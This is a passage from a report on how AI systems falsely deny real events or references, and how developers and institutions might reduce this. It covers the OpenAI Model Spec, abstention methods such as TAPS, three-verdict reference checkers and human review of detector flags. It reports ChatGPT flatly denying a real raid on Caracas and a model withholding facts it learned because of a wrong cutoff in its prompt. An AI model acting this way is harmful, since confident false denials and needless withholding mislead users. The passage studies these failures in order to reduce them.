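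OpenAI (2025) gives more general guidance in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A flat denial of a real event therefore ranks last. Under the Model Spec, a model that isn't confident enough should use a tool, hedge or explain that it can't give a confident answer. But publishing these rules didn't ensure that ChatGPT followed them, since it denied the raid on Caracas about two months after the date of this version.

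Instructions about the cutoff can also keep a model from giving facts it learned in training. In *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that the model cited a June 2024 cutoff from its system prompt and would not reliably state later facts. Another user could get news from as late as June 2025 without web search. If both users were right, the wrong date kept the model from reliably giving facts from up to a year of its training data.

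Outsiders know less about the instructions for chats with search turned on. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that the company publishes one system prompt for each current model, which it uses in some chats with search off. Anthropic seems to have been moving towards automatic search. PromptLayer's *what we can learn from anthropics system prompt updates* quotes a rule for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search automatically when users ask about current news, and *Claude Opus 4.7*, an unsigned comparison of prompts, shows a new "search_first" section in April 2026. None of these documents measures whether the instructions reduced false denials.

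### Setting the confidence threshold outside the model

Training a model to abstain can make it withhold answers it knows, and the developer can't easily adjust its caution afterwards. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called TAPS that separates answering from abstaining. TAPS first trains a model only to answer correctly. A right answer earns 1 point and anything else loses 1, so the model gains nothing by abstaining. A separate program then estimates how likely each answer is to be right and withholds it if the estimate is below a threshold. The developer can change this threshold without retraining the model.

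The researchers tried several ways of estimating confidence, including semantic entropy and probes. Semantic entropy has the model answer the same question several times and checks whether the answers agree in meaning. A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether an answer is right. It takes little computing to run, while semantic entropy needs more for every question. But the developer must have access to the model's internal activity and first train the probe on answers marked right or wrong.

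A model can make fewer errors just by answering fewer questions, so Zhang and colleagues set TAPS to answer the same share of questions as each rival method and compared how many of the answers were wrong. The table shows average error rates over three small open models and three sets of factual questions. R-Tuning is the refusal-tuning method described earlier. TruthRL and UCPO use reinforcement learning to teach a model when to abstain. The third column shows the original model with a probe added and no further training.

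| Rival method | Rival's error rate | Original model with a probe | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL (average of three versions) | 27.4% | 31.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TAPS had only a small and uneven advantage over TruthRL, with a lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons. It did about 5 percentage points better on the one model built for step-by-step reasoning, but 0.3 points worse on average on the other two. The better argument for TAPS is that developers can control it. By contrast, when Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, the share of questions it answered varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings.

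Abstention training also seems to teach a model little about when to abstain beyond what a good uncertainty estimator could supply. Of the questions on which TruthRL abstained, the original models had answered 84.3% incorrectly on average. When semantic entropy was used to choose which of the original answers to withhold, 84.6% of the withheld answers were wrong. TruthRL's remaining advantage over the original models came from answering more questions correctly.

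To reduce false accusations, a developer could use the separate threshold to treat "this paper does not exist" as an answer and require more confidence for it than for ordinary answers, because an error does more harm. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this, and their models answered from memory without web search. An estimator might also fail in some of the cases that matter most. Cheang and colleagues found that a model's internal signals mostly reflect how familiar a subject is. An estimator based on these signals would probably block a denial about an obscure paper, as it should, but it might let through a denial based on familiar but outdated knowledge, such as who is president.

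### Three verdicts and how to word them

A checker that lacks evidence can return a third verdict, "could not be checked", instead of guessing. İlter's second audit recorded failed lookups this way. The table gives suggested evidence requirements and example wording for each verdict on a reference.

| Verdict | Evidence needed | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A reliable record with the same title, authors and venue | "The journal's archive lists this article." |
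| Contradicted | A record that is incompatible with the reference | "The journal lists a different article on these pages." |
| Could not be checked | An empty or failed search | "I found no record in Crossref, which doesn't list every report." |

None of these sentences accuses anyone of inventing the reference. If a record contradicts the reference, the checker should report the conflict and let a person ask what caused it.

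The third verdict can also hide fabrications, as the label "partial match" did in İlter's first pass. Whoever runs a checker should therefore report how many items it couldn't check and have someone follow up on at least the most important ones.

An intermediate label also helps only if the right items receive it. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) counted "Mixed" verdicts from Pangram and GPTZero as human to give reviewers the benefit of the doubt. Pangram flagged none of the human reviews and more than 90% of those that AI wrote with little or no human input. But both detectors labelled a substantial share of AI-polished human reviews as "AI", so the "Mixed" label didn't protect reviewers who followed a policy that allowed polishing.

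The wording should match the evidence as well. Instead of denying the raid on Caracas, ChatGPT could have written something like this, even without searching:

> I have no information about a US raid on Caracas. My training data ends in September 2024 and I haven't searched the web, so I can't tell you whether it happened. I can look for current reports now.

Every sentence in this reply would be true whether or not the raid had happened, and the reply includes no guess about why the user believes it did. If an early search had found nothing, the model could have included the time of the search and a note that reports might not have appeared yet.

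According to PromptLayer, Anthropic told Claude in late 2024 never to call events "unverified, rumors, alleged, or inaccurate". The wording matters because "this is unverified" suggests that nobody has confirmed the event, whereas "I can't verify this" describes only the model's own limits.

A model that can search should do so before answering "I can't tell". Even a careful hedge can make a false claim more believable, as it did in the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues.

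### Whether human review corrects false flags

Many universities and conferences require a person to review a flag before anyone acts on it. No experiment seems to have measured how often reviewers clear people whom an AI-writing detector has wrongly flagged, and how often they defer to the software. Indirect evidence suggests that whether reviewers correct the error depends on whether they can check something the software didn't.

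Reviewers can often check a flagged reference by looking up its record, and Sakai and colleagues overruled their automatic search on nine out of ten flagged papers. An essay has no such record, and a reviewer who only rereads it, already knowing that a detector gave it 100%, may start to find ordinary phrases suspicious. In an experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, ChatGPT's wrong verdicts swayed ordinary readers, though trained reviewers may be harder to sway.

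A reviewer's agreement adds evidence only if the reviewer judges independently. In the earlier example with a 1% base rate, a flagged essay was 48% likely to be machine-written. Suppose a reviewer who hasn't seen the score correctly identifies 70% of human essays and 70% of machine-written ones, and the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. If this reviewer thinks a machine wrote the essay, the probability rises to 68%. If the reviewer thinks a human wrote it, the probability falls to 28%. If the reviewer always agrees with the detector, the probability stays at 48%, even though there seem to be two judgments against the student.

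Universities could help reviewers judge independently by hiding the score and mixing flagged essays with unflagged ones. To measure how much reviewers defer to a flag, universities could give them essays that students wrote under supervision, falsely flag half of them, and compare how often reviewers call each half machine-written. Reviewers would still need drafts or a conversation with the student to do much better than the 70% in this example.

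Workload can also turn review into a formality. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that when reviewers have more cases than they can handle, they approve or reject some in batches with little examination and judge others by signals such as the applicant's reputation. The paper doesn't measure this effect, and its pessimistic assessment of AI detection is based partly on tools from 2023. But the workload argument doesn't depend on which detector an institution uses.

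If a conference receives 5,000 papers with 39 real references each, a checker that wrongly flags 2% of those references will produce 3,900 false flags. Clearing them at five minutes each would take 325 hours. Li and colleagues measured a 17% false-flag rate for Hallucinator on PDFs. At that rate, clearing the flags would take about 2,760 hours, and few conferences could find enough volunteers to examine every flag properly.
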